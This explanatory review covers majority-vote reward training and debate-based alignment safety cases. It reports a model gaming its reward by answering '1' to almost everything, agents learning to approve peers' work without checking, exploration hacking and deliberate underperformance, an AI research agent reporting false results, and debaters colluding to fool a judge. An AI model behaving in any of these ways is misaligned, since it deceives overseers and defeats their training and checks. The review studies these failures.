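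Rewarding a model for agreeing with its own majority vote can destroy its accuracy. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a small Qwen model trained this way learned to answer "1" to nearly everything. Its reward rose from 1.35 to almost 2.00 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of questions whose answer was 1. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar collapse on hard competition problems, where agreement approached 100% and accuracy fell to zero. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Rahman, Shen and colleagues found that only models with extra mathematical training improved under a majority-vote reward. A general-purpose model trained on science questions improved at first but collapsed after about 500 steps.

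These experiments used votes among separate answers, without discussion. Discussion could improve the labels if good arguments win, but when the majority is wrong, the reward still has the same flaw.

However, there is good evidence that wrong majorities often do little damage. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, point out that training adds up the adjustments from many questions before changing the model. At practical batch sizes, a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. The damage depends on whether the wrong labels all push the model in the same direction.

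Suppose that 75 of 100 labels are right and each moves the model one unit towards better mathematics, while the other 25 each move it one unit in an unrelated direction. The right labels add up to 75 units, but the wrong ones mostly cancel, leaving about √25, or 5. With 10,000 questions, the totals are 7,500 and about 50. If all the wrong labels moved the model towards the same mistake, their totals would be 25 and 2,500, so a larger batch would not reduce their effect relative to the right labels.

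Measurements on five models fit this account. The average adjustment from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the one from true answers, within the margin of error. Reversing up to 30% of the true labels at random did not change the direction, but reversing the same share by a single rule based on length did. In one batch, the majority was wrong on 76 questions, yet the combined adjustment still made right answers more likely on 82% of them.

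Wilson and colleagues expect the method to fail where errors are shared, as with widespread misconceptions. Answering "1" to every question is an extreme case of a shared error. They also found that training on true answers still gave better final results, because small differences add up over a full training run.

*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding the majority answer only when agreement is strong, so that the model does not learn from a narrow plurality among scattered guesses. This safeguard would not stop the collapses described above once they were under way, because the answers agreed almost completely even though they were wrong.

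Even a reward based on real outcomes can teach models to accept one another's work without checking it. *PROVE* (2026) proves that, in its game, an agent without evidence maximises its reward by accepting a peer's work whenever that work is right more than half the time. The model it studied solved 86–87% of its tasks, so blind acceptance was rewarded in most episodes, while withholding approval, as the rules required, usually counted as a mistake. The paper calls the result collusion, although it requires no agreement between the agents. A penalty for harmful approvals raises the threshold above one half, but the right size of penalty depends on the peer's reliability, which changes during training.

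### What a safety case would need

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what debate training would have to achieve before a developer could rely on it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

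1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the game.
2. At such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the share of mistakes below a set limit.
4. The system cannot cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

The fourth claim restricts the method to settings where a single mistake does little harm. If one bad answer can waste at most two days of work and the developer retrains the system after every 50 answers, bad answers can waste at most 100 days before a correction. The argument does not cover a system that could cause a catastrophe with one action.

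The first claim has some experimental support. Kenton and colleagues matched proposers and critics from slightly different stages of training. Later proposers did better against the same critic until about 40% of the way through training, and later critics did better against the same proposer until about 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and they did not appear to cycle between strategies. These results are consistent with an equilibrium, but also with both models having merely stopped finding better strategies.

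Buhl and colleagues are most concerned about one version of this problem, exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training cannot reinforce it. For example, a critic might never use an objection it does not want people to learn about. The safety case needs a guarantee that the models are not giving up much reward this way, and nobody yet knows how to provide one. In tests with small models, Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that training removed deliberate underperformance more slowly when judges were weaker or debates were longer.

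One check Buhl and colleagues suggest is to keep training the critic while the proposer stays fixed. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, that reward probably did not depend on the critic holding back. This resembles the matches between different training stages, except that the critic is trained specifically to find what the earlier one missed.

The second claim depends on theorems whose conditions the training runs have not met. Buhl and colleagues had in mind prover-estimator debate, which is meant to make obfuscated arguments a losing strategy. Kenton and colleagues did not test this, because the debates they trained on had only two or three turns and did not split claims into parts. Even at its peak accuracy, the proposer got about a quarter of its answers wrong. Most of those errors probably reflect the limits of the model's ability, since training on true answers still left 22.7%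 wrong. But final-answer accuracy cannot be used to tell honest mistakes from deliberate ones.

The safety case also needs human judgement, or a model's imitation of it, to be right often enough on the questions debaters raise. The Gemini experiment used a fixed model judge instead of people, on problems with definite answers. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive falsehoods to be harder to detect on subjective questions. These experiments did not test the third claim, that continued training keeps the error rate low during use.

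All of this assumes that both debaters are trying to win. Kenton and colleagues warn that models which already have bad aims could easily collude to fool the judge. They propose starting debate training early, before models are inclined to collude, and relying on the opposing rewards to keep them that way. It is an open question whether this works over a long training run with more capable models, because their experiment measured only mathematical accuracy and the quality of the judge's verdicts. Neither would show whether the debaters had acquired aims other than winning the debate.
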